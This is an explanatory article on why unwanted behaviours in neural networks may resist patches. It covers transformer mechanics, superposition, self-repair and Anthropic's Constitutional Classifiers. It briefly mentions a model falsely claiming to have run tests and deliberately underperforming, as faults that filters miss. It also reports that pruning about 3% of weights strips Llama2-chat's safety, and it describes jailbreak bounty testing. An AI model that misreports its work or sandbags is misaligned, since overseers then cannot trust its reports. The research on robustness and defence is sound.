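# Why an unwanted behaviour in a trained neural network may need retraining rather than a patch

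## Networks, behaviours and the ways to repair them

A neural network is a computer program that calculates with a very large set of numbers. People write the outline of the program, but an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers repeatedly until the program does well on examples. The networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude contain billions of these numbers. Sometimes a trained network does something its developers did not intend, such as inventing a source, explaining how to make a poison, or repeatedly mentioning goblins. The developers can then put a filter around it, change a few of its numbers, train it for longer, or abandon it and train another. Which of these is enough depends on how the network produces the behaviour and what the developers expect of a repair.

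### Inside a network

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network as layers of simple processing units, or "neurons", joined by connections of different strengths. The strength of a connection is its weight. In the standard design, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by the connection's weight, adds the products and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function to produce its activation. In an image network, the first layers may respond to edges, which deeper layers combine into more complex patterns such as faces.

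After training, a network's weights stay the same for every input, while its activations vary with the input. A developer who changes a weight therefore changes the network for all later use, whereas changing an activation affects only one run, and the developer has to repeat the change in the next.

Most of today's general-purpose models have a design called the transformer. A language model of this kind cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, an account that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal mechanisms of networks,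 write the work of layer $\ell$ in two steps, leaving out a rescaling operation:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the state that arrives from the layer before, Attn is the layer's attention block and MLP is its feed-forward block. Applying the rule from the first layer onwards gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

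so that the state at any depth equals the original token vectors, $h_0$, plus everything that the blocks have written up to that point.

An attention block moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it calculates how much to draw from that token and from each earlier one, then adds the mixture to the residual stream. A feed-forward block processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer one, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result. Researchers have traced much of a model's recall of facts to these feed-forward blocks. Both kinds of block read from the residual stream and write to it, so the stream is the only channel between layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes.

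The sum helps locate the source of a behaviour because it splits the final state into one contribution per block. However, the contributions are not independent, since each $h_{k-1}$ inside the brackets already contains the outputs of the earlier blocks. Repairing layer 5 of a transformer therefore changes the input to every later layer, which may change those layers' outputs too.

### How training sets the weights

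Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the network's outputs are bad and small when they are good. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers it. For every weight $w$, the computer works out how much the loss $L$ would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this a great many times with different examples. Ordinary training applies the rule to all the weights at once and does not reserve any weight for a particular job. Developers choose the examples, the loss and the layout of the network, but the division of labour among the weights results from training.

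Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then makes the base model into a usable product. Developers show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and reward or penalise the answers it generates (reinforcement learning). This stage needs much less computing power but a lot of human labour. Along the way, developers save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at one moment. Finally, they build the model into a larger system with a chat window, tools and often a filter for harmful content.

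### A bug on a line and a behaviour without one

If a payroll program pays no overtime to people who work forty hours and one minute, a programmer can find the line that compares hours with the wrong number and correct it without changing the other lines. Faults in a program's overall design are harder to fix, but somebody wrote every line and can usually say what it was for.

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) contrasts faults that people introduce into code with misbehaviour that emerges from a network's training. A language model's answer results from the weights of many layers acting together, so there is no single faulty line to correct, and the same weights take part in other answers. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, partly because a layer can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap (superposition).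 Even when researchers find a part that contributes to a behaviour, it may be only one of several pathways, as Barez and colleagues warn.

Sohn and colleagues tried to repair networks directly, as programmers patch code. Their tool, Arachne, considered only the weights leading into the last layer. It selected those that strongly influenced a wrong output and whose adjustment would most reduce the error, then searched for better values. On a classifier of small photographs, it cut the most frequent type of misclassification by 27.5%, though most errors of that type remained. It needed no additional training data and disturbed other behaviour less than retraining did. The tests used small image networks, which are very different from modern language models, and Sohn and colleagues offered the method as a stopgap until someone could retrain the network properly.

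### The repairs, from an instruction to a new model

The table orders the available repairs by how much of the trained model they change.

| Repair | What the developer does | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Adds text to the prompt, telling the model what to do or avoid | All the weights |
| Filter | Adds a separate check that blocks or replaces inputs or outputs | The whole model, including the answer it would have given |
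| Steering of activations | Adds or subtracts a vector in the residual stream while the model runs | All the weights |
| Weight edit | Calculates a change to selected weight matrices (tables of weights) | Every matrix outside the selection |
| Low-rank adapter (LoRA) | Trains a small addition to some weight matrices | The original weights, which return when the developer takes the adapter off |
| Further training | Continues gradient descent on all the weights with new data or rewards | The design of the network and its starting point, the existing weights |
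| Restart from a checkpoint | Goes back to a saved state and repeats the later stages of training | Everything the model had learned up to the checkpoint |
| Retraining from scratch | Trains a new model from random weights, usually on changed data or rewards | Nothing in the old weights |

Everything from the instruction to the adapter counts as a patch because it keeps the trained model and adds or changes only a small part. Steering relies on the idea of a direction. If a model's activations shift in a consistent way when, for example, a request is dangerous, that shift is a vector in the layer's activation space, and a developer can push the activations along or against it.

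These repairs are not ordered by how much they change behaviour. One sentence in a prompt can alter every answer a model gives, while extensive further training can leave a particular behaviour almost unchanged.

"Retraining" can mean training the faulty model further, repeating post-training from a checkpoint saved before the fault appeared, or starting again from random weights. The second option keeps the expensive pretraining and whatever pretraining put into the weights. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and note that developers often keep a released model current by continual fine-tuning to avoid a second pretraining. A report that "retraining fixed it" is therefore of little use unless it is clear which weights the training started from. In what follows, "retraining from scratch" always means starting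 from random weights.

In 2026 OpenAI had to choose among these repairs for a harmless fault, its models' habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that, for future training, the company removed a reward signal that favoured the creatures and filtered texts with creature-words out of the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees testing it in Codex, a coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI therefore used a repair from the top of the table for that model and added an instruction to its prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and barred talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they were clearly relevant to the request.

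### Three tests of a repair

A developer can test whether a repair stops the unwanted behaviour at once, whether the behaviour stays away when somebody trains the model further (durability), and whether the model keeps its other abilities. These tests follow He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*.

Whether a repair stops a behaviour at once depends on which prompts are tested. *PatchBench* (2026) covers repairs that change a model's activations while it runs, and tests them on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. It starts from 400 cases in which a model gave harmful help, because a prompt that the model already refuses leaves nothing to repair. It then tests the same requests in other words, formats and languages, since a repair that works only for the original wording has not removed the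 behaviour. Failures can also be hard to notice because, as Barez and colleagues observe, a steering vector that stops working raises no error. The developer finds out only by testing again.

Tests of whether a repair has harmed other abilities should include harmless inputs that resemble the ones it targets. A model that learns to refuse a question about making a bomb may also begin to refuse one about bath bombs, which would hardly change its average score on a general test. *GlitchPatch* (2026) repairs "glitch tokens", vocabulary entries that a model handles erratically, by replacing them with better-learned pieces before the text reaches the model. This did not lower the general score of any model compared. Methods that intervened inside the network lowered the score by between 0.04 and 0.18 percentage points, because they also affected normal tokens. A loss of that size would not trouble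 most users, but a developer who makes hundreds of such repairs to one model would want to know whether the losses add up.

When developers test a repair, the check they most easily leave out is whether it survives further training. The score that guided Arachne's search had one term for faulty inputs corrected and another for inputs still handled correctly, but none for what happens when training resumes. This is reasonable for a network that won't be trained again. But developers usually update language models, and anyone who can download the weights can train them on anything.

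### Suppression and removal

The goblins also show why durability is a separate matter. While the instruction is in the prompt and works, Codex does not talk about goblins, but its weights are unchanged. OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to bring the goblins back. This is suppression, meaning that the behaviour no longer appears in tests, whether or not the machinery behind it remains. Removal would mean that the machinery was gone, so restoring the goblins would take about as much work as teaching them to a model that never had them.

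If a repair is an instruction, anyone can delete the text and see whether the behaviour returns. A repair that alters weights is harder to check, because nothing marks which part of the network suppresses the behaviour and which part produced it. The definition of removal suggests a test, which is to take the repaired model and a comparable model that never showed the behaviour, train both to show it, and count the examples each needs. If the clean model needs 5,000 examples (the numbers are invented) and the repaired model only 50, most of what produced the behaviour was still in place. If both need about 5,000, the repair removed the behaviour, at least as far as this kind of training can reveal.

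### The claim in a strong and a weak form

A behaviour is "spread" if blocks in many layers contribute to it and no single block accounts for it. The strong form of the claim examined here is that any patch to a spread behaviour, whether an instruction, filter, steering vector, weight edit or small adapter, will fail at least one of the three tests. The weak form is that patches to spread behaviours tend to be incomplete, short-lived or damaging. A single spread behaviour that a small patch repairs on all three tests would refute the strong claim. It would not refute the weak claim, which is about frequency and can only be tested by comparing many repairs across many behaviours.

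Both forms infer how a person can control a behaviour from where the network computes it, and that inference needs its own argument. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, a chatbot's habit of declining dangerous requests. A model may represent refusal in a complicated way across several layers, but researchers have found one direction in the residual stream that moves the model towards or away from refusing. Conversely, researchers can locate a mechanism and confirm that it causes a behaviour without gaining reliable control over that behaviour.

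The case for retraining depends partly on the assumption that it would work better than a patch. Sohn and colleagues argued that this is not guaranteed, because retraining involves chance and may leave the misbehaviour in place or correct it while breaking something the network used to get right.

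## How a behaviour comes to be spread through a network

When researchers call a behaviour "distributed", they may mean that it involves many units in one layer, that it involves many layers, or that it appears in many situations. Refusal can be distributed in all three ways. Within one layer, the signal that a request is dangerous can be a pattern across thousands of units, none of which means much alone. Several layers may each add part of that signal. The model may also refuse in different situations, such as a question about explosives in English, the same question in Portuguese, and a role-play that leads up to it.

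These properties can occur separately. A pattern across many units in a layer is still one vector, which a developer can subtract in a single step. A small intervention can also control a behaviour that appears in every kind of conversation, as in some cases of emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task leads to broadly harmful behaviour. A model may also use many layers to recall one fact that hardly anybody asks about. The range of conversations in which a fault appears is therefore a poor guide to how many parts of the network produce it.

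### Why training does not keep a function in one place

Gradient descent adjusts each weight separately to reduce a loss that measures only the network's outputs. If raising either of two weights would improve the outputs, gradient descent raises both. The loss is no lower when the same improvement comes from changing only one.

A network with two weights is enough to see this. Suppose its output is $y = (w_1 + w_2)x$ and the correct output for $x = 1$ is 1. With the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2$, the two gradients are equal:

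$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = w_1 + w_2 - 1$$

Both weights therefore move by the same amount at every step. If they start at zero, they both rise to 0.5. The pair (1, 0), in which one weight produces the whole output, has the same loss, but training reaches it only if the weights start exactly 1 apart. With a hundred such weights starting at zero, each ends at 0.01, and deleting one removes 1% of the output.

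Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours splitting a total evenly across weights. Two weights of 0.5 give a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while a single weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1.

Unlike these weights, the weights of a real network are not interchangeable. They start from different random values, and the non-linear functions between layers make some units better suited to a job than others, so training can concentrate a function in a few units instead of spreading it across many. Only experiments on the trained network can show which happened.

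### Patterns across many units

The idea that networks store things in overlapping patterns is much older than the transformer. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) compared two schemes in *Distributed Representations*. In a local representation, one unit stands for chimpanzees and another for gorillas. In a distributed representation, each animal is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The network recreates an inactive pattern from its connection strengths instead of keeping a copy of it. Because each connection helps to store many patterns, they found it "impossible to point to a particular place" that holds one item.

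A network of this kind can learn something new without wiping out what it already knows if it changes a very large number of weights very slightly. All the changes help the new pattern, so their effects add up, which Hinton and colleagues called a conspiracy effect. For an unrelated pattern, some changes help and others hinder, so they mostly cancel. For example, if 10,000 weights each contribute one unit of help, the new pattern gains 10,000 units. An unrelated pattern, for which the signs of the contributions are random, typically gains or loses only about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ units. This also makes the new pattern hard to remove by hand, because reversing 100 of the changes removes only 1% of the help.

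Overlap between patterns also produces generalisation. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections leading out of its chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of the same units, so the network now predicts that gorillas like onions too. Generalisation helps the network handle new situations, and it is one way a behaviour learned in a few situations comes to appear in many. But it also means that a repair aimed at one item affects similar items. To restrict the liking for onions to chimpanzees, the network must also learn about similar animals, for example that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions.

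A network can use distributed representations and still have specialised parts. Hinton and colleagues expected different modules for very different things, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. They described this as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A researcher may therefore correctly trace a behaviour to a certain group of layers and still find no unit inside them to switch off.

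### More features than dimensions

Overlap is unavoidable when a layer holds more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data to study how they fit in the extra features. One network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

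A layer can store more features than it has dimensions because each feature is rarely active. Overlapping features interfere only when they are active together, and the non-linear function can filter out small amounts of interference. Large layers also have room for many features that barely overlap, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

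The cost of deleting a feature from such an arrangement can be worked out for three features in a plane. Elhage and colleagues found that the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features is an equilateral triangle, so that their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

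Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension a feature has to itself by dividing its squared length by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the features, itself included. Here, each feature gets $1/(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}) = \tfrac{2}{3}$ of a dimension.

Suppose that the first feature drives an unwanted behaviour. A developer can delete it by projection, which removes from every state $v$ the part that lies along $f_1$:

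$$v' = v - (v \cdot f_1)\,f_1$$

The first feature becomes zero, as intended. The second becomes (0, 0.87) and the third (0, −0.87). Both are shorter than before, and they now point in opposite directions.

This matters when $f_2$ and $f_3$ occur together. Before the deletion, a state made of three parts $f_2$ and one part $f_3$ was the point (−2, 1.73), and no other mixture of the two gave that point. Afterwards it is (0, 1.73), the same point as two parts of $f_2$ alone. Equal amounts of the two features cancel to zero, so the later layers cannot distinguish that mixture from the absence of both. A network trained without the first feature could have put the other two at right angles, but the deletion leaves them on a single line.

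A two-dimensional example exaggerates the damage from deleting a direction. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in magnitude. Related features may overlap more, but even a feature that overlaps the deleted direction by 0.1 keeps $\sqrt{1 - 0.1^2}$, or 99.5%, of its length. If fifty directions at right angles to one another are deleted and the feature overlaps each by 0.1, it keeps $\sqrt{1 - 50 \times 0.01}$, or 71%. A single projection can therefore be almost harmless, which counts against the strong claim, but a long series may do more damage.

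Elhage and colleagues also found that gradient descent has trouble moving from one arrangement of features to another. In a five-feature network, making one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the rest changed the best arrangement from a pentagon to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Training often ended in the worse of the two arrangements, so they trained each network several times and kept the best result. For the same reason, a network that continues training on altered data could keep an arrangement that suited the old data. This is a guess based on networks with a handful of units, and they thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

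*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Deleting one direction would remove only part of such a feature.

### Several layers behind one output

Later layers read only the running total in the residual stream. Suppose three layers each add 2 units along the direction that favours the word "baseball". The effect is the same as if one layer had added 6. Editing one of the three removes a third of the signal, while blocking the direction after the last of them removes all of it. A patch can therefore still work when many layers contribute, as long as they use the same direction and the patch comes late enough.

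The later layers may also respond to the edit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, built like Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated (removed the contribution of) one layer at a time. They did this by replacing the layer's output with output it had produced for other prompts, rather than with zero.

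McGrath and colleagues measured two effects of each layer on the logit of the model's preferred next token, which is the score the token receives before the network converts scores to probabilities. A layer's direct effect is what it adds to that logit itself, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer's contribution is removed and later layers can adjust. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because removing a layer should also harm the layers that rely on it.

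The later layers compensated for part of the drop in the leading token's logit. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of the drop also predicted the size of the response well. At layer 23, a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variance.

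Removing one of these layers to stop the model from naming a sport would have about 30% of the expected effect. However, McGrath and colleagues tested only ordinary facts in one model, and a fault acquired late in training may not have the same support. The cause is also uncertain. Researchers who had seen something similar in GPT-2 suspected dropout, a training method that switches units off at random, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculated that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that can work without them.

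In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for compensation in ordinary text and at a finer scale. They ablated single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, in several families of models. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from The Pile, that model's training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

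Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, and how much a single head's loss was repaired varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair involved no backup at all. Before the final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. A head that supports the likely answer usually points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The network then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta \mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, Rushing and Nanda show that for a head with nothing but this rescaling after it

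$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 (again invented numbers), the logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. The 2% difference in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, a figure they call a rough guide. They at first thought the models were built to repair themselves, but became more cautious because the rescaling looks like a side effect.

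Another part of the compensation came from neurons that normally oppose the head. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the total falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10% of that head's effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens. A list of compensating neurons made from one set of prompts would therefore miss many that matter on another.

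The apparent size of self-repair also depends on how the researcher removes the component. For another head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that replacing its output with zeros shrank the divisor on every token they examined, while replacing it with output from unrelated text did so on about 91% of them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats setting a component to zero and setting it to its average as two doses of the same intervention, and its subtitle refers to the "semblance" of self-repair. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues report is specific to their way of removing a layer and shouldn't be treated as a constant of language models.

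### Backups that stay silent

Some compensation does come from components that can do the job of disabled ones. In the best-known case, GPT-2 has to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. Certain heads copy the name, and when researchers disable them, heads in later layers begin to copy it. Rushing and Nanda found that these backup heads already copy names in other texts. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the usual heads receive, the backup heads started copying at once.

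Rushing and Nanda speculate that an early layer marks the residual stream to indicate that a name is needed. The first head able to supply the name does so and clears the mark. If that head is missing, the mark stays and a later head responds to it. Repair would then be an ordinary result of successive layers improving a guess. They also give evidence against this idea, since heads that look up the previous token or continue a repeated sequence do not appear to have substitutes. If a patch changed one of those functions, other heads might not compensate.

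A silent backup is hard to find beforehand. Suppose either of two heads, A and B, can produce a behaviour, but B works only when A is missing. Removing B from the intact network changes nothing, just as removing an irrelevant component would. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes measuring the effect of removing B twice, once in the intact network and once after removing A, and using the difference. The effect grows from zero to the whole behaviour for a backup, but stays at zero for an irrelevant component. This growth agreed with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 cases set aside for testing. On eight further models from six architecture families, the backups the method picked did better than comparable random choices.

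If this holds up, a developer can repeat the search after each deletion until no backup appears. By the end, the developer may have deleted so many components that the repair hardly counts as a patch, and each component may have had other uses.

### Layers that reverse their neighbours

Layers can counteract each other even when nothing has disturbed the network. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average for neighbours was about −0.2, so each layer partly undid the one before it. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The pattern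 was absent early in pretraining and grew as pretraining went on. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not have it.

They then altered the contribution of one layer and measured the effect on the next. Doubling the contribution made the next layer's output point more strongly against it. When they removed the contribution, the next layer added something pointing in the same direction as what was missing, most of all in early layers. Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in use, and that this response may have a separate cause.

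The next layer weakens some disturbances and strengthens others. For a small disturbance $\Delta$ along certain directions, its response is approximately $\lambda\Delta$, leaving $(1+\lambda)\Delta$ in the stream. Among the strongest parts of a layer's output, Patrawala and colleagues found many values of $\lambda$ near −1, where the disturbance nearly disappears, and a smaller group near 0.5, where it grows by about half. A steering vector could therefore vanish or grow one layer later, depending on its direction. They think the next layer's correction may be why effective steering can require pushing a feature to ten times its highest natural value, since this correction starts to fail once the earlier layer's output is more than doubled. They propose steering along directions that the next layer leaves unchanged, but have not tried it.

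### Functions that take up little of the network

However, there is also evidence that a behaviour can depend on a few parts of a network. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that Llama2-chat models need about 3% of their weights for safe behaviour but not for usefulness. When they searched instead for ranks, which are independent directions within the weight matrices, the figure was about 2.5%. Removing either set destroyed the models' safety but left their usefulness in place.

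If refusal had been a fault, this would have been a good patch by two of the three tests, because the behaviour stopped and the other abilities survived. The result counts against the view that large language models mix everything with everything. Still, 3% of a model with seven billion weights is 210 million weights, and they may lie in every layer. The experiment also shows only that safety fails without these weights, not that they could produce it alone.

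Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, tried to move an ability by copying a few weight matrices from one model to a closely related one. They chose the matrices whose activity differed most between the two models on mathematics problems. With answers limited to 128 tokens, copying 64 matrices from Phi-3-mini into Phi-3.5-mini raised the newer model's accuracy from 16% to 26%, while the older model scored 30%. Yoon and colleagues take this as evidence that mathematical ability is localised. The result is suggestive at most, because they used only 50 questions, so the gain is from 8 correct answers to 13, and they report the best result from five choices of how many matrices to copy.

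When a function is concentrated in one part of a network, that part can differ between models. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) examined five models with 1 to 3 billion weights, using 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral prompts from each of two collections. In Qwen2.5, the difference between the two kinds of prompt was greatest in the feed-forward blocks of the first few layers, and a small share of the neurons accounted for much of it. The layers that stood out in TinyLlama were also early, but in Llama-3.2-3B they were layers 19 to 23. A developer therefore cannot assume that the location found in one model is the right place to edit in another.

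### Active components and necessary ones

Beniwal and Singh also made small edits to the weights of layers they had flagged because toxic prompts produced much stronger gradients there than neutral ones did. Editing the feed-forward blocks lowered the share of replies that one safety classifier judged unsafe by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B. Editing the flagged attention blocks alone raised that share by 4.6 and 3.6 points, even though both kinds of block had stood out at about the same depth. Beniwal and Singh suspect that the attention edits caused refusals that the classifier counted as toxic, so some of the rise may be measurement error.

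A component can be active during a behaviour without being necessary for it. It may detect the situation but have no influence on the answer. It may contribute to the answer, but other components would compensate if it were removed, as happened with the attention layers that McGrath and colleagues removed. Or it may work against the behaviour. The late feed-forward blocks in their model suppressed a token most strongly when earlier layers supported it most. A search for active components would flag these blocks along with the layers they oppose, but deleting the blocks would make the token more likely.

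Inactivity doesn't show that a component is irrelevant either, since a backup may stay inactive until the usual component fails. To find out whether a component is necessary, a researcher has to remove it, check whether the behaviour stops, and look for substitutes if it does not. Choosing which weights to edit is also difficult, because the layer where causal tracing locates a fact is not always the best one to change.

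## Filters and instructions placed around the model

A developer who cannot find the weights behind an unwanted behaviour can still add a filter or a standing instruction around the network. Neither requires knowing which layers produce the behaviour or how many contribute to it. But neither changes the weights, so anyone who can download the model can run it without the filter or instruction.

### What happens to a request

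An input filter may process a user's request before it reaches a chatbot's main model. The filter is usually a classifier, a second trained network that scores how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category. If the score exceeds a threshold the developer has chosen, the system refuses the request without running the main model. Otherwise the request goes to the model together with the system prompt, a text that the developer writes once and the software places before every conversation.

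The model processes the system prompt as earlier text, which changes the activations at later positions and therefore the probabilities of the next word. Post-training usually makes a model give such instructions extra weight, but nothing guarantees that it will follow them, and the rest of the conversation can make it less likely to do so.

An output filter scores the model's answer. Chatbots display answers while still generating them, so the filter cannot wait until the answer is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, describes a filter trained to estimate after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer, but it cannot take back what the user has already seen.

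Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to permit (explaining high-school chemistry) and what to forbid (purifying restricted chemicals). A language model wrote examples of both, which were used to train these classifiers. To cover a new danger, the developer changes the list and retrains the classifier. This repair also involves training, but of a separate network with a single task.

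### Rare faults and false alarms

Suppose that a model produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad, and that a filter catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It stops 95 bad outputs and lets 5 through. It also blocks 1% of the 999,900 good outputs, which is 9,999. The share of blocked outputs that deserved it is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

The filter performs this badly because the fault is rare. If 10,000 of the million outputs were bad, about half the outputs the same filter flagged would be bad. With only 100 bad outputs, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.01% to do as well. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more bad outputs through.

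A filter's catch rate depends on where the bad outputs come from. If a fault is accidental, new cases will probably resemble past ones. But people who want forbidden material look for cases the filter misses, so a rate measured on accidental faults is a poor guide to how many of their attempts it will catch.

### Faults that a single output reveals

Filters suit faults that are recognisable in the text itself, such as a banned word, a private telephone number or instructions for making a nerve agent. Even then, a word list may be too crude. OpenAI's instruction against mentioning goblins made an exception for when they were relevant, and a word list could not make that distinction.

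Other faults cannot be detected from a single output. "I ran the tests and they all passed" reads the same whether it is true or false, so a filter would need a record of what the model ran. Slight underperformance is even harder to detect, because a model performing at its full ability also writes some mediocre answers. To detect it, the developer has to average over many answers and know how well the model can do. A harmful plan may consist of steps that users request every day, such as renting a server, copying a file and sending an email. A filter that examines the whole sequence might recognise the plan, but it has to judge what the steps are for.

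Filters also only withhold outputs. If a model falsely claims to have run tests, a filter can block the claim, but the tests still have not been run.

Some answers look harmless until one knows the question, so a filter can sometimes recognise more if it has the request as well as the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's successor to the earlier system, replaced the separate input and output filters with an "exchange classifier" that scores the two together. Paid testers found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in this version, but it needed 50% more computing power.

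### How well current filters work

Sharma and colleagues first tested a strict system. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants together spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a mistake in the surrounding software let it keep sending text after the classifier had flagged it. The system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make a chatbot nearly useless.

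Sharma and colleagues then built a usable version, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content, and tested it on requests about chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training data, while the model alone blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, although the rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the model with it took 23.7% more computation. However, the human testers had spent their thousands of hours attacking the earlier system, which refused 44% of traffic, rather than the usable one.

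Cunningham and colleagues did have people attack a system with a low refusal rate. They reduced the cost by checking in two stages: a cheap check covers all traffic, and only what it flags goes to a more expensive classifier. In the final system the cheap check is a linear probe, which takes the guarded model's own activations $\psi$, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the products and converts the total into a probability:

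$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(W^\top \psi + b)$$

Here $W$ holds the learned weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already calculated the activations. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

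The probe worked best when it used every layer, so the signs of a harmful exchange may be spread across many layers and still be easy to detect with one weighted sum. Detecting a distributed signal is easier than deleting it, because a probe can add up the partial signals without disturbing anything that depends on them. But a probe is fitted to one set of weights, so if the developer trains the model further, the model's activations may shift and the probe may need retraining. A classifier that uses only the text does not depend on those activations.

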